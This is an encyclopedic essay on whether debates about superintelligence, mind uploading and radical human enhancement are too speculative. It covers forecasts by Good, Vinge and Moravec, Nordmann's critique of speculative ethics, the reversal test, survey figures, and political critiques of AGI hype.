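# Are Superintelligence, Uploading and Radical Human Enhancement Too Speculative to Debate?

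## What has been predicted, and why it is called speculative

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Its adherents, and many people who would reject the label, have predicted machines far more intelligent than any human, minds that run on computers after a brain scan, and bodies that do not wear out. As of late 2026, nobody has produced any of these. Philosophers and computer scientists have still argued about them for about sixty years, and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020), a handbook survey, includes a section on runaway machine intelligence alongside those on privacy and bias. Other scholars object that the discussion is too speculative to be worth having. "Speculative" can mean several things, and which meaning applies depends on the prediction.

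### The predictions

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in a 1957 book for the belief that humanity can transcend itself as a whole species. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* lists an earlier use, in a 1940 paper by W. D. Lighthall. Transhumanists disagree about a good deal. Some hope to merge with computers, while others want to stay biological and rewrite their genes. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More, who wrote an early definition in 1990, calls it "a little daring" to speak of one transhumanist philosophy. Bostrom adds that transhumanism does not depend on the feasibility of the most radical technologies, so a proof that uploading cannot work would leave most of the outlook intact.

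Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition concerns only performance, so a superintelligence need not be conscious.

The statistician I. J. Good had described much the same thing half a century before. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next faster or larger. Good's premises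 imply that the machines keep getting better, but it is an extra assumption that the improvement speeds up or grows. If the gains shrink, as in 1, ½, ¼ and so on, improvement can continue forever without the total ever exceeding 2. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found that Good had already described the mechanism in 1959, and that Alan Turing in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long.

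The singularity is the predicted point at which such self-reinforcing progress transforms the world beyond ordinary prediction. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about the accelerating pace of technology. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied it to machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He held that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era, and that without superhuman intellect there would be no singularity, only a glut of riches. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the case for the singularity in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Bostrom notes that the word is still used both loosely, for any rupture caused by accelerating technology, and narrowly, for sudden, radical change caused by self-improving AI. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile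 overview of the whole genre, describes another version, in which human and machine intelligence merge.

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. In the best-known early description, *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagines a robot surgeon who opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models that layer. The surgeon feeds the program the same inputs the tissue receives and adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly. The patient then presses a button that lets the program drive the neighbouring neurons in place of the tissue. If nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the program wakes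 up in a new body.

Radical enhancement is technology meant to remove human limits. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet already wondered whether the human life span might grow without any definite limit. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) distinguishes radical enhancement from ordinary aids such as glasses, which improve vision only while they are worn and leave the body's limits unchanged. An unlimited life span, a new sense or a direct link between two minds would change the limits themselves. Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thinks these depend on breakthroughs that look theoretically possible at best.

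### Three meanings of "speculative"

Grba defines speculation as thinking beyond the factual by combining imagination with extrapolation from what people know. Tomorrow's weather forecast is speculative by that definition, so critics must mean something narrower. They may mean that no instance of the predicted thing exists, that nobody knows how to achieve it, or that no measured trend points towards it.

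Nordmann gives the loss of the Netherlands to the sea as an example of a future that people discuss sensibly. It has not happened, but the physical mechanism is familiar and the warming is measurable. Nordmann argues that the public satisfied itself on both points before it started to debate remedies.

Moravec's forecast of human-level machines had a different weakness. He began with the retina, the best-understood large part of the nervous system. Its million output fibres each deliver about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, which makes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000 and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. By his chart, computing power per dollar had improved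 a thousandfold every twenty years, so a supercomputer would reach the human figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. (The compromise matters less than one might fear: at that rate, getting it wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by about seven years.)

So he had a measured trend and an example of human-level intelligence in the human brain, though not in a machine. He lacked a demonstrated route from fast hardware to a mind. He thought the neural networks of his day were best at tasks a slug could learn, found that conventional AI programs had no common sense, and put his hopes in robots that would retrace the evolution of animals. The route was still unclear more than twenty years later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of researchers, conducted in 2012 and 2013, which got 170 replies.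 Asked which approaches might contribute most to machines able to do most human jobs, 32.5% of respondents included methods "currently completely unknown" among their choices. Among those who had attended conferences on general AI, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited AI authors did.

Sometimes a prediction lacks only a trend to support it. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) pointed out that deep-brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease through electrodes in the brain, can also alter moods and even personalities. Suppose someone had predicted that year that healthy people would buy such implants to improve their moods. The device existed and surgeons knew how to fit it. But the prediction would also have needed evidence that the number of healthy buyers was rising from year to year, and the treatment of Parkinson's patients does not provide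 that evidence.

It can be hard to tell whether a trend supports a forecast. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices with which paralysed patients spell out words on a screen. The patients had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, four years later, and the minute-taker expected something like the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress kept up. A straight line through the two points gives about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while ordinary speech runs to several hundred. A twentyfold gain every four years gives about 180,000 letters a minute in 2020 and overtakes speech around 2012 or 2013. Neither projection matches the forecast, and two data points are too few to choose between them. Nordmann's more basic objection is that a thought has content and faster spelling is not a step towards transmitting thoughts, so there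 was no relevant trend to extrapolate.

### Conditional claims and forecasts

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, usually by some date or with some probability. A conditional claim is that if one thing happened, another would follow. Good made both in the same paper. He claimed that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion if anyone built one. He also forecast, in a passage Vinge quotes, that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so the forecast failed, but the conditional claim is no more or less plausible than it was in 1965.

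Müller and Bostrom put one question of each kind to their respondents. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the median answer was 2040. They then told respondents to assume that such machines exist, and asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within thirty years. The median answer was 75%. Someone who thinks that human-level machines will never come can still answer the second question. To get a forecast of superintelligence one has to put the two together:

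P(superintelligence) = P(superintelligence, given human-level machines) × P(human-level machines)

The survey's figures give a 50% chance that human-level machines arrive by 2040 and a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years of their arrival. Assuming human-level machines have to come first, the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%, though this is only a rough figure because medians do not multiply exactly. A reader who accepts the 75% but gives human-level machines a 1% chance of arriving by 2040 gets less than 1%. Quoting the 75% alone makes superintelligence sound much nearer than the respondents thought it was.

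The same passage can be read as a thought experiment or as a claim about what may happen. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec says that readers may treat the brain surgery he describes as a thought experiment, since it makes the philosophical point anyway, but that he regards it as a real possibility for the foreseeable future. A plan to escape death by uploading needs evidence about scanners, while a thought experiment about personal identity does not. Nordmann uses the phrase "foreshortening the conditional" for sliding from "if this technology came about" to treating the technology as on its way.

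Some other claims fall between the two. Bostrom writes that superintelligence or uploading, if it came, could radically transform the human condition, and that the prospect therefore deserves serious attention even from people who think it quite improbable any time soon. The claim about its effects is conditional, but the conclusion that it deserves attention requires its probability to be above zero, and how far above depends on what else needs attention.

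### Physical and technical possibility

Nordmann distinguishes between what the laws of nature allow and the smaller set of things human beings can build. He accuses enthusiasts of moving from the first to the second without noticing.

The dispute over molecular nanotechnology illustrates the difference between asking whether a technology is physically possible and asking how soon it could be developed. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied that non-biological assemblers were impossible. Bostrom (2005) defended Drexler to the extent of saying that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. But he acknowledged that, if assemblers are physically possible, it is still very hard to determine in advance how difficult they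 are to develop and how long it will take. He also reported that billions of dollars were going into nanotechnology but that little of the work fitted Drexler's vision.

The argument for uploading has the same structure. If a brain is matter obeying ordinary physical laws, there is reason to think that a sufficiently detailed model would behave as the brain does. This supports the physical possibility of uploading, but it does not supply the tools and knowledge that Moravec's surgeon also needs. These include a scanner that maps the chemistry of living tissue in three dimensions, electrodes that can override chosen neurons, and what he calls "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture".

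Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Competition may explain why people would build the technology if they could, but it has no bearing on whether they can. In the same essay, Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. At Moravec's rate of improvement, three orders take twenty years and ten take sixty-seven. Vinge allowed that if the gap is ten orders, hardware progress might level off before closing it, and the singularity might never happen.

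### The charge and the parties to it

Critics charge that a debate about states of the world that have not occurred lacks evidence, standards or use. It lacks evidence because nobody can observe what has not happened. Vinge himself gives the critics some support, since he defines the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded", and anyone who accepts that definition has agreed that present knowledge runs out at the point of most interest to the debate. On standards, Nordmann and Rip complain that hardly any institution checks claims about future technology against reality or holds people to account for them. On use, they argue that ethicists have limited time, and that studying machines that read thoughts leaves less of it for devices already in hospitals. A debate can have one of these failings without the others. Lawyers, for example, argue about hypothetical cases without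 evidence that they will ever arise, but have fairly strict standards for what counts as a good argument.

Nordmann criticised the ethics of nanotechnology as too speculative, and Grunwald concluded that, if the charge holds, large parts of that field are misguided. Nordmann's case against ethics built on imagined technologies is the first of five positions, and it is aimed at both enthusiasts and alarmed opponents. Political critics such as Grba hold that talk of superintelligence serves the AI industry and hides the harm its products already do. Empirical sceptics are willing to discuss the singularity but think the forecasts go beyond the evidence. Philosophers who defend reasoning about technologies that do not exist argue that it is legitimate and can be disciplined, and that waiting for the technology may mean waiting too long. Others would keep foresight but limit it by rules, so that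 people reason only about futures they can understand from existing technology and institutions.

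## Nordmann's case against ethics built on imagined technologies

Nordmann wrote *If and Then* after an Oxford conference on life extension and enhancement in March 2006, and published it in the first issue of the journal *NanoEthics*. In it, he calls himself a reluctant ethicist and complains that other ethicists, whether hopeful or alarmed, make an incredible future seem credible by debating it seriously.

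### What Nordmann leaves alone

Nordmann does not object to debates about enhancements available today. Viagra and cosmetic surgery raise ethical and political questions that don't depend on hypotheticals.

He also exempts thought experiments, as long as nobody presents them as foresight. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and philosophers learn from the scenario without believing in the demon. Nordmann recommends a thought experiment about enhancement, in which people who could have any body and any mind ask whether they would keep roughly the ones they have. People can discuss immortality this way for as long as they like and find out what they value, because nobody has to settle whether it is coming.

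Nordmann describes two approaches to emerging technologies that avoid the fault. Ethicists can examine what is already going on, such as what researchers promise funders and how funders divide the money. Or they can wait until a definite problem turns up, as the toxicity of nanoparticles did. He objects when they treat a possible problem as though it had already arisen.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann's clearest example of foreshortening the conditional concerns ageing. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He accepts that conditional as true and legitimate. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can achieve immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder, and everybody has a duty to support the research, however remote its prospects.

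Unlike the people in the original conditional, who refuse to hand over a treatment they have, those in the foreshortened version have no treatment and doubt that one is coming. Their doubt deprives nobody of anything. Someone who gives the research a 1% chance of success has some reason to fund it but must weigh it against research with better odds, and a funding agency that rejects research because it is unlikely to succeed has not killed anyone.

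So the inference is as bad as Nordmann says, but it is less clear that anybody made it. He cites the life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But de Grey was comparing the moral worth of two ways of saving a life, and the accusation against doubters is Nordmann's reconstruction. A person could agree with de Grey and still expect that ageing will never be defeated.

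His newspaper examples are more convincing. In the *Guardian*, Madeleine Bunting reported a prediction that within thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants. She argued that this was not far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under debate. By that reasoning, any forecast counts as sober if someone else makes a sufficiently wild one. Nordmann thinks growth curves can have a similar effect. The computer industry used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a roadmap, which helped to make it true. But enthusiasts apply the same curve to technology in general, where no such roadmap exists.

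Nordmann admits that some people handle the same scenarios with care. He grants that the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert heavily qualified their claim that someone might in theory tap a person's brain without that person's knowledge. He says a German conference of legal and data-protection experts took up the same prospect in 2006 with far fewer qualifications. An author can therefore discuss such a scenario without foreshortening, by keeping the claim conditional and saying how likely the condition is.

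### Conflation and the straw man

Another device, which Nordmann calls "conflation", makes all technology look alike. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had written that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport systems are all attempts to transcend our nature, and asked whether they make us less human. Nordmann replies that plumbing made the world more manageable for creatures who kept their limits, and never aimed to transcend anything. Such technologies do change people, but they bring new dependencies and kinds of ignorance along with new powers. They are also mostly collective projects, whereas transhumanists want upgrades for individuals.

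Nordmann sums up the difference as engineering *for* the body and mind versus engineering *of* the body and mind, and claims that all known technology is the first kind. He foresees counterexamples, and offers in a footnote to limit the claim to technology "known to and understood by me". His own list of technologies that leave human limits unchanged includes vaccination, yet a vaccine changes the body itself, often for years. He could reply that he is distinguishing attitudes towards technology, not the size of the changes. But we cannot infer from an attitude what engineers will be able to build, so the distinction cannot show that radical enhancement is far off.

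Caplan's remark cannot show that it is near, either. In the lines Nordmann quotes, Caplan makes a moral point, that using technology on ourselves is neither new nor shameful, and he forecasts nothing. He does not make the mistake Nordmann describes there, though a reader who took those lines as a reason to expect enhanced humans would.

The straw man is the sceptic who supposedly denies that human beings have ever changed. Nordmann accepts that there is no fixed human nature but is still a sceptic. Jürgen Habermas also rejects the appeal to an unchanging essence, and he objects to some technological visions because they would upset the way modern people understand themselves. Nordmann concedes that Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass do seem to rely on such an essence. The straw man therefore resembles some real opponents, and the mistake is to attribute that view to all of them.

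### The reversal test

Nordmann thinks a subtler version of the straw man appears in Bostrom and Ord's paper on intelligence, *The Reversal Test* (2006). Bostrom and Ord suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and the other with a much less reliable one. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

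To detect the bias, they take someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall and ask about lowering it. Most people think that would be bad too. These people then owe an explanation of why the present level should happen to be the best one in its neighbourhood. The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let G(x) be how good the consequences are when intelligence stands at x, and let x₀ be its present level. For a small change h, if G is smooth,

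G(x₀ + h) ≈ G(x₀) + h·G′(x₀)

A small increase helps if G′(x₀) is positive, and a small decrease helps if it is negative. Both changes can do harm only if x₀ is at or very near a peak, and most points on a curve are not peaks.

According to Nordmann, this leaves people to either believe that human nature cannot be improved or endorse cognitive enhancement. He also argues that the burden of proof is reversed. People who call for action on global warming have to produce evidence, he says, whereas here the people who refuse to prepare for an unknowable future have to show that they are not biased.

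*The Reversal Test* does not support the charge of a false dichotomy. Bostrom and Ord say that a preference for the status quo can be justified, and they discuss four ways to pass the test. Evolution may already have tuned a parameter, as it probably tuned the ratio of heart size to body size. The change itself may cost too much, so the United States might sensibly keep its old units of measurement. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or someone may hold that we owe benefits only to people who will exist whatever we decide, and so have no duty to create cleverer people. Bostrom and Ord argue at length, rather than assume, that all four fail in the case of intelligence. They also leave open whether enhancement might be wrong for reasons unrelated to its consequences.

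They also demand nothing from people who refuse to prepare. Their paper opens by supposing that a safe and affordable method exists, and they address those who think its long-term consequences would be bad. Someone who expects no such method to appear therefore doesn't need to answer their argument.

Nordmann has a better case against their conclusions. They claim to have strengthened the case for *developing* genetic enhancements as well as for using them, and suggest that there may be strong reason to try to do so as soon as possible. Here they do drop the "if", because whether to develop something depends on the cost, the odds of success and the dangers along the way, and they had assumed a finished, safe product at the start.

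They also mention in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict when a proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. Nordmann is troubled by the very large enhancements, so the test is weakest where his opponents would most need it. Clarke (2016) also concludes that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognised, and that they missed a way for opponents of change to meet the burden.

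### Human-level AI by 2050

Nordmann repeats his complaint about the burden of proof in response to a passage on artificial intelligence. As Nordmann quotes it, Bostrom (2006) wrote in *Welcome to a world of exponential change* that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, seems "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". Bostrom added that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false". He concluded that people should also consider the possibility that someone will build intelligent machines within fifty years.

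Nordmann calls this an inference from lack of certainty to equal probability. He then paraphrases it as the view that if we cannot be sure something is impossible, we have sufficient reason to take it seriously. These are different claims, and Bostrom does not quite make either of them in the passage. If an assumption is unwarranted to the extent that it is likely to be false, his opening comparison does imply at least even odds, but only that AI arrives within some thousands of years. He says only that the absence of human-level AI in 2050 "could well" be a false assumption, which someone who put the chance of such AI at 20% could also say. "Could well" is also stronger than "not certainly impossible", since a person may be unsure that telepathy is impossible without thinking that people could well be using it in 2050.

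The quoted lines give no evidence for the "could well", and Nordmann is right to ask for some. Bostrom had offered a little in an earlier essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He argued that computers would almost certainly reach the brain's computing power well before 2050, and that the software problem must be soluble in principle, since humans already have human-level intelligence. He found it hard to analyse rigorously how long the software would take, and added that without evidence we should not rule out either an early or a very late arrival. But that does not make the two equally likely, just as a doctor who cannot rule out either of two diagnoses may think one ten times as likely as the other.

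Nordmann compares Bostrom's reasoning with that of creationists who say that creationism belongs in the classroom because evolution, too, lacks absolute proof. The comparison seems unfair. Biologists have an enormous body of evidence for evolution, which the creationist asks us to ignore. In 2006 nobody had comparable evidence that human-level AI would be absent in 2050. Anyone who plans for 2050 on the assumption that it will be absent is also relying on a forecast. Nordmann could reply that he makes no forecast and merely declines to spend time on the matter, but deciding that a possibility deserves no time requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is.

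### The contrast with climate change

Nordmann uses global warming as his model of how to meet the burden. People first asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it. Those questions are about the past and present, and answering them requires no assumptions about breakthroughs. People looked for remedies only afterward, and Nordmann remarks that no one is calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. Advocates of enhancement skip the stage of finding out whether the "if" can be satisfied.

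This is good advice where a danger builds up slowly and leaves a record. It is less helpful where one discovery could supply the missing capability, because there may be no earlier trend to examine. Requiring evidence of a trend before any ethical debate would screen out most fantasies, but also any real danger that arose from such a discovery. Even for climate change, establishing the trend first did not guarantee a timely response, and Nordmann himself doubts that governments are doing enough.

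### Credibility, attention and intelligibility

Three general arguments underlie Nordmann's examples. One is that nobody should take foresight seriously if it rests on credulity and sleight of hand. This works against the arguments he examines, but a bad argument leaves its conclusion about as likely as it was before. Nordmann therefore needs a way to recognise a reasonable extrapolation. He suggests asking whether a scenario supports research that somebody is funding now. That would at least have separated the two kinds of nanotechnology in 2007. Adam Keiper, in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007), reported that the United States government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology and had spent none of its research money on Drexler's molecular machines. But funders listen to promises too, and Keiper also complained that officials of the National Science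 Foundation, which pays for research, were making claims close to transhumanists' dreams.

Another argument is that ethical concern is scarce. Nordmann's example of a neglected subject is deep-brain stimulation, which could already return a patient with tremors or severe depression to nearly normal life at the flick of a switch. He finds this disturbing as well as impressive. It suggests technical dependency and even remote-controlled humans, and he would not call such people enhanced even if they held the remote control themselves. (He is extrapolating here too, though from a device in use.)

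Nordmann and Rip developed the point in 2009 in a reply to the editors of a book on nanoethics, who thought that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip argued that the editors had not accounted for the other questions ethicists could have worked on instead. They added that worries about the most futuristic visions can cast suspicion on ordinary laboratory work.

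The principle is sound, but applying it requires knowing how much attention the speculative questions take and where that attention would otherwise go. Nordmann and Rip counted more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, but did not say how many were speculative. The history of nanoparticle safety does not fit the argument well either. Keiper quotes the nanotechnologist Vicki Colvin, who in 2002 was stunned to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year. Speculative nanoethics can hardly have caused that gap, since a year later the people who would go on to write it were still complaining that little had been written on the ethics of nanotechnology. Over the next few years the ethics papers multiplied and researchers began dozens of toxicity studies. This does not prove that attention is unlimited,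 since toxicologists and philosophers are mostly different people, but there is no sign that one subject took attention from the other.

Nordmann's most ambitious argument is that talk of enhanced human beings is unintelligible. He holds that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, because whatever we want for a changed self is something we want now. He also holds that there is no standpoint from which to say that humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and suggests that a crowd of them might start fighting one another. To make enhancement sound meaningful, people have to think of a human being as a technical system with separate functions and then describe each function in comparative terms, such as "stronger" or "smarter". Bostrom and Ord's single parameter x is an example of this.

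Nordmann may well be right that nobody can picture a wholly transformed person. Bostrom and Ord nearly concede this when they imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music or poetry. Bostrom and Ord infer that we too may be missing goods we cannot imagine, but Nordmann could infer that the tribe had no way to judge the change. Smaller changes are easier to assess. Nordmann agrees that it is easy to wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, and objects only to getting there by engineering instead of practice. His argument also does not extend to harms, because people can judge that they do not want to be killed by a superintelligence without imagining what it is like to be one.

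### Allies

Nordmann's strongest support came from other writers on nanotechnology. Keiper pointed out that a development may be conceivable without being possible, and possible without ever happening. If it happens, it may not happen as people expected, and even if it does, it will have consequences that nobody intended. Each of these uncertainties lowers the probability of a detailed scenario, though a vague prediction such as "machines will do most jobs" can come true in many ways. Keiper contrasted nanoethics with bioethics, which in the 1960s applied old methods to medical practices that already existed. But he thought ethicists would become shallow if they simply waited for technology and then caught up, and he agreed that deciding what to do now requires some predictions.

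Nordmann cites Petra Gehring, a critic of speculation in bioethics. She argues that bioethicists validate a particular way for the future to make claims on us. People plan, reflect and prepare accordingly, and in this sense the predictions help produce the future.

The physicist Richard Jones met Nordmann at a working group on enhancement and described his views sympathetically in *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Jones lists what Nordmann wanted instead of more speculation: a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth, an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and scientists with the courage to distinguish in public between the physically possible and the technically feasible. Nordmann wanted someone to investigate the "if", which the debates he criticised had taken for granted.

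### Anticipating the world as we know it

Nordmann's later work focuses less on tricks of argument and more on what anyone can anticipate at all. In *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann (2008) proposed treating nanotechnology as a change in the present. He wrote that even if nobody can expand human memory before 2100, researchers are already experimenting on links between brains and machines, and some people already resent their bodies because of the bodies they imagine people having in the future. Ethicists can study both the experiments and the resentment without forecasting the future.

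Nordmann went further in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, a discussion paper he finished no earlier than December 2013. It distinguishes a trivial sense of "the future" from a non-trivial one. In the trivial sense, the future is a later moment in the world as we know it. Firefighters who train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant are preparing for that kind of future, as are people responding to rising sea levels. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a different era that new technology has brought about, in which people have different values. Mind-reading machines belong to that kind of future. Nordmann thinks trying to anticipate a non-trivial future is incoherent, because we would have to know how society and its members will have changed by then. He also thinks it would be paternalistic to judge future people's technologies by our own standards.

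Nordmann still allows people to imagine other worlds, provided they treat them as proposals for people like us and not as previews of the future. He gives the same brief answer to the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who had defended speculative ethics partly by appeal to thought experiments. He has a longer-running disagreement with David Guston, a scholar of science policy. Guston fears that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann replies that people who brace themselves for a future have already accepted that it is coming, and are less free as a result.

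Nordmann's charge of paternalism proves less than he wants, because what people build or ban today will affect their successors even if nobody thinks about those effects or everyone declines to judge them.

The line between the two futures is also hard to draw. Nordmann counts the firefighters' crash as part of the known world because "versions" of such events have happened before, but much depends on how loosely one may use that word. Near the end of the same paper, he lists brain–machine interfaces among the things that are part of our world only as hopes, dreams and promises, though in 2007 he had described paralysed patients using one to spell.

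## The charge that talk of superintelligence serves industry and hides present harms

Nordmann objected to the way people reason about imagined technologies. Political critics care more about who gains from such reasoning. They claim that predictions of superintelligence express an ideology, help companies sell AI, and draw attention away from harms AI already causes. A reader can accept any of these claims without the others. For instance, the predictions could express an ideology without helping sales, or help sales without distracting anyone from present harms.

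### The ideology behind the predictions

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks that they group together. *TESCREAL*, a page from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, lists them: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early, libertarian kind of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Longtermists hold that the welfare of the far future should be a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then.

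Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they answer that the values behind much of this effort descend from Anglo-American eugenics.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives a more detailed history. The transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s were often hostile to government. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and emphasise safety and fair access. Gleiberman argues that effective altruists later adopted the same aims and called them longtermism. She calls the method "inoculation", which means admitting a project's dangers early so that critics have less to attack.

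The move from speed to safety may have been less tactical than she suggests. In a 2003 paper that she quotes, Bostrom calculated that settling the nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ human lives. If the settled galaxies then supported lives at a constant rate for a billion years, lowering the chance of losing that whole future by one percentage point would be worth as much as settling them ten million years earlier. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to put safety far ahead of speed, whether or not doing so improves the movement's reputation.

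Gleiberman is more persuasive when she argues that the premises rule out a permanent ban. She quotes Bostrom as saying that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed", which would make such a ban a catastrophe. Someone who sees no duty to fill galaxies with people would find a ban much easier to accept, so the ideology does affect the policy. Grba makes the related objection that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both nuclear holocaust and a fair and sustainable world that never makes another major technological advance.

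It is less clear that the seven outlooks belong together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls them a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. Gleiberman's own history includes transhumanists who broke with the Extropians over politics, and she grants that effective altruists hold diverse views. People also don't need to hold any of the seven outlooks to want to avoid being killed by a machine.

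Dale Carrico, a scholar at Berkeley, had attacked the same futures long before anyone coined the acronym. On his blog, *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), he called them "superlative" and likened them to religious talk of providence and apocalypse. He thought such talk discouraged people from arguing over the terms of technical change and so suited whoever already held power, even if the powerful would disown the wilder predictions. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he distinguished progress, which people struggle for in pursuit of declared political ends, from destiny, which seems to arrive by itself. Vinge was talking about destiny in this sense when he remarked that the singularity will happen if it can. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance and adds that a treaty would lower it is not, so Carrico's criticism applies to only some predictions.

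### What companies gain

O'Sullivan argues the commercial charge forcefully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. He points out that many of the loudest warnings come from people who are building the systems they warn about. If a company might be making humanity's last invention, investors may stop judging it by ordinary measures. He thinks this explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, which some estimates valued at $500 billion when he wrote. In his view, the warnings also make executives look like reluctant guardians who need huge sums and little interference. And if AGI is coming anyway, each company can say it must hurry because a less careful rival might get there first.

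O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman came back and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit had been the aim all along. The episode suggests that a board with a mission to protect humanity had little power against the company's main funder. But it is weaker evidence that talk of superintelligence makes money, since by O'Sullivan's own account people drop such talk when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

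Critics can also advertise a product by accident. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology but condemns the technology instead of praising it. For example, a promoter might announce a machine that will outthink everybody, and a critic might call it terrifying, when neither has checked whether the machine can do it. Nordmann made much the same complaint about alarmed ethicists.

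Critics who focus on present harms can make this mistake too. O'Sullivan writes that generative AI has flooded the public with synthetic content and made it "impossible to distinguish truth from fabrication". That claims a much larger effect than he shows. The remedy in either case is to test the product, since a warning based on what a system did in a test is not criti-hype, however alarming it sounds.

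### How expectations attract money and law

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future change what people do now, whether or not the statements come true. A promise can attract attention and then money, which gives researchers a target to meet and rivals a reason to enter the field. Even people who doubt the promise may join in because they expect others to act on it. The usual example is Moore's law, which chip makers used as a roadmap.

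O'Sullivan describes the same process in AI. Investors provide money because AGI seems near, researchers follow the funding, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research then lose people and funds. He adds that investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, while the public bears much of the cost of the data centres if they don't.

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the point to law by examining how competing views of AI risk shape what governments regulate. They compare people who warn of catastrophe, "accelerationists" who want to unleash AI, and scholars who emphasise present harms. Because all three groups press their views on the same officials, it is hard to say which group produced a given law.

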